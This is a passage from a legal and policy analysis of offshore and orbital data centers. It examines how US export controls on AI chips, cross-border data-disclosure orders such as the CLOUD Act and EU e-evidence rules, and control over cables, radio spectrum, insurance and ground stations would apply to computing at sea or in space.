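Section 744.7 covers items for a foreign ship in port. An exporter may send a chip to the ship without a license only if it could also send the chip without one to the country where the ship is docked, to the country of registration, and to any country whose government or nationals control, lease or charter the ship. The table applies this test to H200 chips for the imaginary Atlantic platform with a Panamanian flag and an Irish operator, assuming that someone tows it into port to load them:

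| Port | Flag | Who controls the platform | License needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Panama | Irish company | No |
| Singapore | Panama | Irish company | Yes, because of the port |
| Rotterdam | Russia | Irish company | Yes, because of the flag |
| Rotterdam | Panama | Irish company, on charter to a Chinese one | Yes, because of the charterer |

A flag of convenience therefore doesn't help a Chinese operator get chips, and it can hurt if the flag belongs to a country on one of the lists.

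The EAR are less clear about chips delivered by supply boat on the high seas. In October 2024 BIS added a note about rocket launch platforms in international waters, because companies had asked how to treat them. A shipment to such a platform counts as an export to the country that owns or controls the platform, or on whose behalf it is operated. BIS wrote that the note mainly concerns spacecraft and related items, so it doesn't strictly settle how the rules treat a barge full of servers.

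The Census Bureau, which collects export records, uses the code "IW" for shipments to international waters. If a shipment needs no license, the exporter must report the destination as the nationality of whoever takes control of the goods. The records would show chips for the Atlantic platform as exports to Ireland.

Even an American company that takes its own servers out to sea is exporting them, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.13 Export* includes taking an item out of the country "in any manner". One company complained in comments to BIS that it seemed to need a license even when no foreigner was involved. BIS referred it to the definitions and the launch-platform note. An American-controlled vessel like Panthalassa's involves no listed country, so the company probably doesn't need a license to put to sea.

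A change of flag after the chips are aboard is harder to classify. If the Panamanian platform moved to the Russian register in mid-ocean, the chips would not travel from one country to another, and the test for items going aboard in port would no longer apply to them. The EAR have no general provision that makes reregistering a ship an export. But under the American rules on military goods, as published on FindLaw, transferring the registration or control of a warship or other vessel on the munitions list to a foreigner is an export wherever the vessel is.

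Export controls would still constrain a platform that switched to a Russian flag. Replacement chips would need a license, and entering a Russian port would take the chips already aboard into Russia. If a Russian company also bought the platform, BIS would very likely treat the sale as a transfer of the chips to a restricted user.

BIS has announced that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule and may respond with import restrictions or new license requirements. The announcement did not mention ship registries, but a flag state such as Panama would have good reason to take the warning seriously.

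### Why a launch is not an export

Launching a "spacecraft, launch vehicle, payload, or other item into space" does not count as an export under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, even though the rocket takes its payload out of the United States. As of June 2026, eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* still contained the same exclusion for military goods. The November rule amended the part of the EAR that contains the launch exclusion, but BIS's summary of the changes doesn't mention launches.

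The exclusion comes from the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984, under which launching a payload does not make it an export. Two years earlier, a Texas company had needed an arms export license from the State Department to launch the first privately funded rocket to reach space. Before the act passed, a House committee found "significant deficiencies" in the laws that applied to such launches, according to Ground Based Space Matters' *ITAR and the FAA's Exclusive Licensing Jurisdiction* (2020). Because the exclusion is set by statute, BIS couldn't end it for AI chips by rewriting its own regulation, and Congress would have to change the law.

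An American company can buy any number of chips, put them in satellites and launch them from Florida without applying to BIS for an export license. The FAA still reviews the payload.

The exclusion covers only the launch. Shipping a satellite to a foreign spaceport beforehand is an export to that country. Kazakhstan, home of the Baikonur launch site, is on list D:1, so the chips would need a license. The satellite would usually need one even for a friendlier country, because BIS controls spacecraft more broadly than AI chips.

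### Selling a satellite that is already in orbit

The EAR treats some sales of satellites in orbit as exports, even though nothing physically moves. Its definition of an export includes a transfer by someone in the United States of a spacecraft's "registration, control, or ownership". For satellites that service or assemble other spacecraft, a transfer to anyone abroad counts. For all others, including data centers, a transfer counts only if the recipient is in, or a national of, a D:5 country. A matching provision covers resale by owners outside the United States, so a French buyer would need a license to resell an American satellite to a Chinese company.

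Shipping AI chips to the United Arab Emirates requires a license because the country is on list D:4. But selling an Emirati company a satellite full of the same chips is not an export under the spacecraft provision, because the Emirates are not on list D:5. The buyer would still need software and technical data to fly the satellite, and sending those abroad may require a separate license. BIS would then be deciding whether to release the software and data, and it might have little interest in the chips.

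The word "control" could also cause problems. A Chinese customer that rents all of a satellite's computing for its whole working life gets nearly everything an owner would want except the ability to steer. But because the American company would still operate the spacecraft, BIS would have to stretch the provision to treat the lease as a transfer of control.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

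For years, a Chinese company could lawfully rent advanced chips that no one could lawfully ship to it. The chips stayed where they were, and the company received the results over a network. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and it repeated this view in 2014.

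The November rule partly closes this gap. Section 744.24 requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they are going to a data center that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. That is roughly 760 H200s, or about as many as five of Panthalassa's planned commercial vessels could power. The imaginary Atlantic platform, with a few hundred chips, would be under the limit. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

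Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over many small sites, because BIS adds together the computing in "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share work and data as a unified whole. That description fits a fleet of wave-powered vessels that share jobs over satellite links, and it fits a constellation of laser-linked satellites even better.

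The rule also covers operators that start serving restricted customers after the chips arrive. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "contestable assertions" about whether some of the earlier arrangements were legal.

The rule's wording covers data centers "wherever located", which would seem to include orbit. But the license requirement applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, and an American satellite company may never make one:

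- If it launches from Florida and rents its chips to a Chinese laboratory, the launch is not an export and the chips stay with their owner.
- If it serves only Americans at first and signs the Chinese customer later, the use of the chips changes. But an in-country transfer has to take place within a foreign country, and orbit isn't one.
- If a European company buys the chips and ships them to French Guiana for launch, that shipment is an export. The seller needs a license if it knows about the Chinese customer.

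For this purpose, a chip launched from Florida is more like one that stays there than one shipped to Malaysia. The rule doesn't require a license to rent out chips on American soil either. BIS or a court might read the terms more broadly to prevent such an obvious evasion, but nobody has tested this yet.

Other American rules apply to people instead of items. An American company may not knowingly help foreigners develop weapons of mass destruction or support certain countries' military intelligence, and in May 2025 BIS warned cloud companies that training AI models for customers engaged in either could break these rules. The rules would apply to an American operator in orbit, but would not stop it from serving an ordinary commercial customer in Shanghai.

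### What Congress has considered

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate access to a controlled chip over a network in the same way as a shipment of the chip. The bill would treat chips in Florida, Malaysia and orbit alike, because BIS could act without first finding an export. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by late June. In June, members of Congress Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, describing rented computing as a major loophole. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that their bill would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspicious customers, so an operator that wanted such customers would not have to report them.

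The politics shifted in November, when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the remote-access rule as the first policy response to the scandal. *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (Talking Points Memo) reported that many Republicans also signaled support for tighter controls.

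Another bill, the Chip Security Act of 2025, would require advanced chips to have some means of verifying their location. In the usual proposal, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the computer times the exchange. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 km of the computer. Nvidia has developed software that works on this principle.

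The method would be much less precise at sea. A reply from a ship using satellite internet might take 40 milliseconds, which proves only that the ship is within about 6,000 km of the station measuring the delay. For a station on Guam, that range includes a large part of the Pacific and most of China. A coastal state could require a ship to report its position by other means, but crews can switch off or falsify ordinary tracking signals.

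Radar constantly tracks satellites, and an owner can't secretly move one to China. But BIS can't tell from a satellite's location who is using its chips.

### Smuggling and inspection

Smugglers have moved large numbers of controlled chips without needing ships or rockets. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Huang, who had long played down the problem, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips.

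Prosecutors have described fairly simple ways of evading the controls. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors alleged that others involved had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York alleged that the defendants in another case had sent servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia and set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to count.

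If the New York allegations are true, inspection can fail even in a warehouse that officials can drive to. BIS has few officers abroad, and they need the host government's consent to visit. On the high seas, they would need the flag state's consent, a boat and the ship's position. A dishonest buyer could order chips for a floating data center, sell them in China and claim they were at sea. The buyer would first have to explain why it needed a ship, but the false claim might then go undetected for months.

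Nobody can inspect or steal chips in orbit, and satellites in low orbit burn up at the end of their lives, so a chip that has been launched will never reach a Chinese data center. Any smuggling would have to happen before launch. A company could report that a satellite carried 100 chips, install 20 and sell the rest, and no later inspection could prove the report false. To catch this, officials would have to count the chips before the rocket left. The FAA's payload review does not require a count, and BIS has no obvious occasion to make one, because a launch from American soil needs no export license.

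## Reaching data and computers through the company that controls them

A court can usually get data from a computer at sea or in orbit without sending anyone there, by ordering a company within its jurisdiction to retrieve it. A court could do this to MacroMaxx, the imaginary company that kept its email on Sealand, and to most customers of real data havens.

### Control instead of location

American courts developed this rule for paper records. Under the "possession, custody or control" test, a company must produce data it can obtain, wherever the data is stored. A legal right to demand the records counts as control, and some courts also count the practical ability to get them. A parent company normally controls the records of a subsidiary it owns outright, but a subsidiary may have no way to demand its parent's records.

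In the early 1980s a New York grand jury investigating tax evasion demanded records from the Swiss commodities trader Marc Rich & Co. The company objected that the records were in Switzerland. A federal appeals court ruled in 1983 that the test for producing documents was "control, not location", and the trial judge fined the company $50,000 a day. Swiss authorities then seized many of the documents to keep them in the country. By the time the company settled in 1984, it had paid about $21 million in fines.

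In another case, prosecutors served a subpoena on the Miami office of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records held at its Caribbean branches. Disclosing the records could be a crime in the Cayman Islands, a haven for financial secrets. An American court nevertheless fined the bank $25,000 a day, for a total of $1.825 million, and an appeals court upheld the fine in 1984.

These fines were for civil contempt, which is meant to make someone obey rather than to punish past disobedience, so they end when the person complies. Someone who cannot comply has a defense, but usually not if they made compliance impossible themselves, as the fraudsters with the foreign trust had done.

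### Yahoo in France, Yahoo and Skype in Belgium

In April 2000 two French groups, an antiracism league and a Jewish students' union, sued Yahoo in Paris because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site, which ran on servers in California. On 22 May the court ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France, according to the U.S. Ninth Circuit's ruling in *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006).

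Yahoo objected that it had no technical means of complying fully, so the French court appointed three experts. They found that Yahoo could identify about 70% of its users in France from their network addresses, and already did so to show them advertisements in French. Two thought that asking visitors their nationality would raise the figure to almost 90%. In November the court gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which it would face a penalty of 100,000 francs (about €15,000) a day.

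Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the French orders unenforceable in the United States. The trial judge agreed, on free speech grounds. In 2006 an eleven-judge appeals panel dismissed the suit without settling the free speech question. Six of the judges voted to dismiss, three because they thought the suit was premature and three because they thought the court had no jurisdiction over the French groups.

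By then the dispute was mostly over. Early in 2001 Yahoo had banned most such items from its auctions, for reasons it said were unrelated to the French case, and the French groups never asked for the penalty. But their lawyer told the Ninth Circuit that they would not give up the right to enforce the judgment in France. An American ruling could have protected Yahoo's money in California, but not any assets it had in France.

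Belgium went further by pursuing Yahoo, which had no office there. In 2007 a prosecutor in Dendermonde wanted to identify the people behind Yahoo email addresses used for fraud. Yahoo told the prosecutor to go through the United States government under a legal assistance treaty. A court fined Yahoo €55,000 in 2009, and years of appeals followed. In 2011 a Brussels court ruled for Yahoo, holding that the prosecutor could not validly serve the demand merely by sending it abroad electronically, according to the Belgian legal news site Lexgo.

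Belgium's highest court disagreed, and in December 2015 it upheld a fine of €44,000, half of it suspended. The Brussels Times' *Confirmation of Yahoo fine for refusing to collaborate with Belgian police* reports that the court's main reason was that Yahoo offered email in Belgium and took part in the local economy. The court pointed to Yahoo's Belgian web address and its advertisements aimed at Belgian users. It saw no extraterritorial jurisdiction, since no Belgian official had to act abroad. According to Lexgo, an earlier ruling in the case had noted that Yahoo could avoid the duty to cooperate by excluding Belgian network addresses.

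A Belgian court reached a similar result in 2016, fining Skype €30,000 for failing to help investigators listen to a suspect's calls. Skype argued that its main office was in Luxembourg and that it had no Belgian branch, according to Mondaq (2017). It also said its system gave it no technical means to intercept calls. The court replied that Skype had designed the system itself. Belgium's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019.

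The Belgian approach gives a popular service very little protection from any country where it seeks customers, though a company that dislikes Belgian law can stop doing business in Belgium.

### Microsoft's emails in Dublin and the CLOUD Act

American law at first seemed to give authorities less reach than Belgian law did. In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over account information it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, because they were on a server in Dublin. Its American staff could have copied them from the United States. The trial court held Microsoft in contempt under an agreement that let the company appeal.

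In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft. The government had relied on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which does not mention data abroad, so the court presumed that the act did not apply overseas. The judges reasoned that the act's main purpose was to protect users' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would collect the emails. They declined to apply the control test because Congress had used the word "warrant", and warrants had traditionally applied only within the United States.

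A dispute over Google's records soon exposed a problem with that rule. Google's network automatically split files into pieces and moved them between data centers in different countries, so a file's location could change while investigators were preparing a request. Only Google employees in the United States could access the data, so asking another government for help would have been pointless. In February 2017 a magistrate judge in Philadelphia ordered Google to produce the data.

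Congress settled the matter in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act. A provider must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether inside or outside the United States. The government got a new warrant for the Dublin emails, and the US Supreme Court dismissed the old case as moot. The statute covers email providers and companies that offer storage or processing to the public, so it would cover an American company that rents out servers on a ship or a satellite. It can also cover a foreign company that does enough business in the United States for an American court to have jurisdiction over it.

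The act also allows agreements that let foreign authorities send demands directly to American providers. Britain's took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Under the British agreement, police in London can obtain a suspect's emails from a provider in California without asking the US government each time, as long as they are not targeting an American.

### European orders since August 2026

Under the GDPR, European regulators can order a foreign company that serves people in Europe to stop using data unlawfully and can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. A company with no establishment in Europe usually has to appoint a representative there.

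The EU applied the same approach to criminal evidence in a regulation that took effect on 18 August 2026. It lets a court in one member state order a provider in another to produce data "wherever the data may be located", according to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger. By comparison, the EU's existing investigation orders take up to 120 days and treaty requests take ten months on average, according to European Commission figures cited by ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology site.

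According to *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026), a guide for American companies, the EU's e-evidence rules can cover a provider that has no office or servers in the EU. A provider is covered if it has a significant number of European users or aims its marketing at them, but not merely because Europeans can open its website. It must name an office or representative in the EU to receive orders. If it ignores an order, the country where that representative is located can fine it up to 2% of its worldwide turnover, and the representative can be liable for the same fine.

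The regulation covers only criminal proceedings and doesn't allow live interception (Salgado, Propp and Giacometti, 2026, *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*). A judge must approve any order for the content of messages, and the suspected crime must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

These rules would greatly weaken the imaginary Atlantic platform. A German judge who wanted a customer's files for a fraud case could send an order to the operator's office in Ireland and expect the files within ten days. Panama, the flag state, would have no part in the procedure.

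The system has started unevenly. In August the law firm Bird & Bird, writing on Conventus Law, counted eleven member states that had passed the national laws it depends on, six with drafts and ten with no public progress. The eleven included Denmark, which the regulation does not cover. Portugal published its law two days after the start date, according to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026). France had not passed one by late September, so its magistrates could not use a procedure already open to German and Italian judges, according to Loupia's *Les magistrats français réclament l'outil européen qui doit accélérer leurs enquêtes numériques* (2026).

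The gaps also protect some providers for now. Under the Commission's informal guidance, authorities cannot send these orders to a provider that could not name a representative because its host country has not yet passed the necessary law. Investigators can still use the slower routes.

Authorities had begun issuing orders by late September, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026), but no count of them seems to be public. Most will probably go to Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European offices. ComplexDiscovery reported that the Irish justice minister expected more than 600 providers to name a representative there and to receive hundreds of thousands of orders a year.

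### How much computing the United States could reach

A state can use this method only on companies it has power over, so it matters which companies run the world's data centers. For their study of data centers outside the United States, Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries in 2024. They used an AI search tool to find news reports, government announcements and industry reports, then checked the entries by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. A company counted as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it.

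| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The percentages are rounded. Among investment with a known operator, American companies' share was about 75%.

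Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing the United States could claim jurisdiction over. They started with an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is on American soil. Assuming that American companies run 48% of the rest, they reached a total of 76%:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

That figure is rougher than the 48%. The industry estimate covers only the very large data centers of the biggest cloud companies, while the 775 projects include national supercomputers and plans that may never be built. The study also uses money as a proxy for computing power, though the two don't always rise together. Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources, which would make the American share look too large. The study's search prompt also asked about "partnerships with large companies", which may have turned up more projects with American cloud firms. On the other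 hand, American companies may run some of the projects with no known operator.

The study does not measure what each operator can do. Its list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power for customers' own servers. Such a company may be able to switch off a customer's machines without being able to read the data on them.

### Data the company cannot read

A provider can hand over only the data it has. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia demanded records from the makers of the encrypted messaging app Signal. They could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected, because they kept almost nothing else.

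A provider that holds a key is less protected, because a court can order it to hand the key over. In 2013 the FBI demanded the encryption keys of Lavabit, a small American email service, to monitor one user. Its owner first supplied them as eleven pages of tiny print. The court fined Lavabit $5,000 a day until he handed over a usable copy, and he then closed the service.

States can also try to make a provider change its system so that it can read data in the future, as Belgium in effect demanded of Skype. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encrypted backups to new users in Britain, after the government reportedly demanded access. Agreements under the CLOUD Act may neither require providers to be able to decrypt data nor prevent them from decrypting it.

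A server can store encrypted data, but it has to decrypt the data for most kinds of processing. Some recent AI chips decrypt data only inside a protected part of the hardware, so an operator could truthfully tell a court that it cannot read a customer's files, which is roughly what HavenCo had hoped for. But a court could still order the customer to produce the files, as in the MacroMaxx example.

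### When another country forbids disclosure

A company may break one country's law by obeying another's. American courts handle such conflicts through comity, or respect for other countries' laws and interests. They consider how important the data is to the case, how specific the request is, where the data originated, whether investigators could get it another way, and how much the decision would harm each country's interests.

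A foreign law against disclosing evidence seldom stops US courts from ordering its disclosure. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that American judges could order French companies to produce evidence despite a French law against giving it to foreign courts. France had rarely enforced the law. In 2019 a US appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks in an investigation of North Korean finance. The banks said that Chinese law barred them from producing the evidence and that prosecutors should request it under a treaty, but the courts found that China had a poor record of answering treaty requests.

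The CLOUD Act lets a provider challenge an order to disclose data if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure could break the law of a country that has an agreement with the United States. The EU has no such agreement. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data out of the EU, so an American demand for a German customer's files can still leave a provider with conflicting obligations under American and EU law.

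European orders can in turn conflict with American law, because the Stored Communications Act generally forbids American providers to give foreign governments the content of messages. A provider can object to a European order within ten days, but not merely because the data is outside Europe. If it objects, a court in the country that issued the order weighs the two states' interests. Judge-Raza notes that an order to preserve data causes less difficulty, because the provider doesn't have to disclose anything. The EU and the United States were still negotiating an agreement when Salgado and colleagues wrote in June 2026.

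A data haven could try to exploit these conflicts by making disclosure a crime. The Cayman Islands had such a law, and the Bank of Nova Scotia still had to pay. A company is likely to obey a secrecy law only if it has more to fear from the haven than from the country demanding the data. Few companies large enough to need much computing would have more to fear from a small island or an obscure flag state.

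### Operators with nothing to lose

A country's orders work much less well against a company that has no staff, money or valued customers there. Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, including many of Europeans. France's privacy regulator fined it €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not shown that it was complying. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no European office and disputes that the GDPR applies to it. The Dutch regulator responded by examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, which could make travel to Europe risky for them.

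The EU requires foreign providers to name a representative, which is meant to solve this problem, but a company willing to ignore an order may also ignore that requirement. A data haven run by Russians from Russia, with Russian customers, would have little reason to answer a German court. Germany would then have to act against the businesses the operator depends on, or find a customer within its reach.

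Such an operator can't safely open a German office or hold money in a German bank, and its staff may face arrest if they travel to Germany. Companies that want to serve ordinary businesses seldom accept those terms.

### An order to stop computing

The CLOUD Act and the EU's evidence regulation cover only preserving and disclosing data. A state that wants a computer switched off needs a different law, though it can send the order to the same company. The French order to Yahoo was partly of this kind, since it required Yahoo to stop showing pages to people in France.

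A Belgian court gave a broader order in 2015, telling Facebook to stop recording the browsing of people who had no Facebook account or pay €250,000 a day. Lexgo reported that an appeals court then found that Belgian courts had no jurisdiction over Facebook's Irish and American companies. In 2018, in a separate stage of the dispute, a Brussels court again ordered Facebook to stop. Both orders were meant to protect people in Belgium, not to shut down servers elsewhere.

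An order to stop a computation altogether would also affect customers in other countries, whose governments may resist. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned the refiner. India had not joined the sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

Courts also find it harder to check that a company has stopped a computation than that it has handed over data. A court can see whether files have arrived, but if the operator of the Atlantic platform reported that it had ended a customer's job, an Irish judge could not easily tell whether it had moved the job to another machine. Delay also matters more, because a ten-day deadline may be soon enough to collect old emails but too late to stop a computation that takes a week.

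The company named in the order may also lack the kind of control needed to carry it out. A cloud company that runs its own servers can usually end a single job remotely. Equinix might have to cut the power to a whole rack, and a firm that only manages software on the Atlantic platform might be unable to cut the power at all.

### The sovereignty objection

Many governments regard these orders as a way around their borders. American police may not search a server room in Dublin without Ireland's consent, but they could get the same emails with a warrant to Microsoft. Ireland told the American courts that it had not given up its sovereignty and was willing to consider a treaty request. Others worry about depending on American companies. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American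 authorities without France's approval.

Defenders reply that the state uses force only at home, because it orders a company under its own jurisdiction to act and no police officer crosses a border. A 2001 cybercrime treaty, joined by dozens of states including the United States, requires each member to be able to order anyone on its territory to produce data in that person's "possession or control". Under the treaty's official commentary, this includes data the person doesn't physically hold but can freely produce from that territory. The Google case also shows that a file's location may have little to do with any country's interests. And if location decided the matter, criminals could choose which police were able to investigate them.

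These replies work better for some orders than for others. If American investigators want an American suspect's email, Ireland has little at stake beyond hosting the server. It has much more at stake if the suspect is Irish and the conduct is lawful in Ireland. Any state can also use the same method. Chinese authorities jailed the writers Wang Xiaoning and Shi Tao after Yahoo allegedly supplied information about their accounts, and in 2007 Yahoo settled a lawsuit brought on their behalf. The argument that a company must obey the law wherever it does business would have supported China's demands too. A defender of cross-border orders therefore needs a further limit, such as review by an independent judge or a refusal to help punish political speech. The European regulation has limits of this kind. The country where the provider has its representative can refuse some orders that would clearly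 violate fundamental rights.

The objection applies more strongly to orders to stop computing than to orders for data. Copying emails from a server in Dublin leaves it running, but shutting down a data center there could deprive Irish hospitals and businesses of a service they use. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would have to negotiate with host countries before using American operators to stop computing there.

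This objection protects a data haven at sea or in orbit less than it protects a data center in Dublin. The haven is not on any country's territory, and its flag state or state of registry may have no citizens who use the service and no need for it. If an Irish court ordered the Atlantic platform's operator to shut it down, Panama could protest, but it would have much less at stake than Ireland did in the Microsoft case.

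## Control through network links, radio licences and payments

An operator with no staff or money in Germany can ignore a German court, but its customers' banks and internet providers cannot. In *Who Controls the Internet?*, Goldsmith and Wu built a general theory of internet regulation on this point. As Gannon explains in *The Middle Lane on the Information Superhighway*, they argued that a state can control forbidden material without reaching its sender or recipient, because the material has to pass through intermediaries that are easier to regulate, such as telephone companies, internet providers and card companies. These firms have little reason to take risks for one customer. According to *Tangled Web*, another review of the book, even erratic enforcement makes it unprofitable for them to break the law.

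Goldsmith and Wu wrote that government controls "need not be perfect to be effective". Gannon compares such controls to a speed limit, which some drivers break but still deters most people from driving much too fast.

In a passage quoted in *Establishing Legal Order in the Digital World*, Jonathan Zittrain had already listed the places where a state could step in as data travels: the source, the source's internet provider, the networks in between, the recipient's provider and the recipient. When the source is abroad, a state can usually be sure of reaching only the last two. Zittrain's *Internet Points of Control* discusses a Pennsylvania law that let the state's attorney general obtain court orders making internet providers block child pornography. A federal court struck the law down in 2004. Providers trying to block fewer than 400 sites had also blocked more than a million innocent ones,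 because many sites shared the same network addresses.

Kerr (2007), in *Enforcing Law Online*, found Goldsmith and Wu's argument persuasive but thought the reality was more complicated than their short book suggested. Mueller (2006), in *The New Cyber-Conservatism*, accused them of "premature triumphalism" about the nation-state. The experience of bulletproof hosts partly supports the critics, since even McColo briefly found another carrier within days. The theory works best where an operator has few alternatives to a link and the remaining suppliers also fear the objecting state.

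### Cables, fuel and ports

Under Article 79 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state can set conditions for cables that enter its territory or territorial sea. In the United States, a 1921 law requires a license to land a cable from abroad. Google and Facebook helped pay for a cable of about 13,000 km from Los Angeles to Hong Kong. They had laid much of it by June 2020, when a committee led by the US Justice Department recommended that the FCC refuse the Hong Kong connection. The companies dropped that connection and used the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines.

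If Portugal disconnected the imaginary Atlantic platform, its operator could run a new cable to Morocco, which would probably cost tens of millions of dollars and take a year or more. A satellite dish would take only days to install, but the connection would be slower and the operator would depend on a satellite company.

The flag state licenses a ship's radio equipment, and a coastal state can restrict its use in territorial waters. Governments also decide which frequencies satellite dishes may use. An order on the FCC's agenda for 19 November 2026 would open more of the 28 GHz band to dishes on ships, planes and vehicles, according to Jspace News' *FCC to weigh 28 GHz rule for moving satellite terminals* (2026). But the satellite company has more immediate power over the platform than these regulators do, because it can disconnect a dish remotely. The platform would then need another satellite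 company, preferably from a country that did not share the first company's objections.

Only some designs depend on fuel deliveries. Generating 13 megawatts for Del Complex's imaginary barge would take roughly 60 metric tons of diesel a day. A small tanker would have to visit every few weeks, and any state with power over the supplier could stop the deliveries. Panthalassa's wave-powered vessels avoid this problem, but they would still need a port for major repairs. States have no general duty to open their ports to foreign ships except in an emergency, so an operator that lost access to one port would have to find a country willing to admit its vessels.

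The *Satoshi* failed because it could not get insurance, and many ports refuse uninsured ships. Some oil tanker operators have found substitutes for their usual insurers. In December 2022 the G7 countries and their allies barred their insurers and shipping companies from handling Russian crude sold above $60 a barrel. Those insurers covered most of the world's large ships. Russia and its traders responded by buying old tankers and using Russian or obscure insurers, and within two years such ships were carrying most of Russia's seaborne crude. Russia had a state's money and a product that large countries wanted to buy. A single data center would find it much harder to build a parallel insurance market.

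### Radio filings and ground stations

A satellite that uses radio needs frequencies free of interference from others. Governments coordinate these through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. A company cannot apply itself, so its government files the planned frequencies and orbits and negotiates with governments that filed earlier. If the system passes review, the ITU records it in a master register, which entitles it to protection from interference by later systems. The government normally has seven years from its filing to bring the frequencies into use.

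If one government refuses to file, a company can look for another. In 1988, Tonga claimed 16 positions in geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above the same point on the equator, and planned to rent them to foreign companies. After other operators protested, it settled for six. Small jurisdictions still license satellites that serve large markets. The FCC's *Space Bureau and Office of International Affairs Seek Comment on Satellite Market* (2026) puts the number of satellite systems approved for use in the United States at more than 200. Foreign administrations, including those of Gibraltar and Papua New Guinea, license about a quarter of them.

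The EU's draft Digital Networks Act would tighten the rules for satellite operators that rely on a non-EU country's ITU filing. They would have to show that the country resolves harmful interference and can immediately hold them to account for unlawful use. An operator could then lose its European frequencies because it had chosen a lax government, a more serious penalty than ships usually face for flying a flag of convenience.

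Laser links need no ITU filing because the ITU's radio rules stop at 3,000 GHz, far below the frequency of laser light. Most satellites, including Starmind's, will still need radio for commands, at least as a backup. The FCC wants to make more frequencies available for commands because they are acutely scarce, according to DLA Piper's *FCC considers “spectrum abundance” for emergent space operations* (2026).

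A radio licence also gives a regulator only limited power over a satellite's computers. Under the overhaul the FCC proposed in 2025, applicants would certify that they could stop transmitting immediately if they caused interference, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Seeks Comments on Complete Overhaul of Satellite Space and Earth Station*. The processors could keep working after the radio stopped and send their results by laser.

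A country can regulate a ground station on its territory much as it regulates a cable landing. The United States has traditionally licensed each site separately. In October 2025 the FCC proposed replacing this with a single nationwide license and a registration for each site (TLP, *FCC Publishes NPRM Proposing to Modernize Space and Earth Station Licensing Processes*, 2025).

Losing a ground station can be a serious problem for a satellite that can't relay data through other satellites. A satellite 550 km up can typically exchange data only with stations within about 1,000 km of the point below it, and it passes out of range within minutes. In 2020 the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation decided not to renew its contracts to serve Chinese satellites from its ground stations, including some in Australia and Chile. China could still use its own stations, an antenna site in Argentina and a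 fleet of tracking ships, but a startup would have fewer alternatives.

Laser links between satellites make each ground station much easier to replace. One satellite can pass data to another until the data reaches a satellite above a friendly country, so in principle the whole network needs only one station. An operator would still want several, because one station limits how much data can come down and clouds can block a laser link to the ground.

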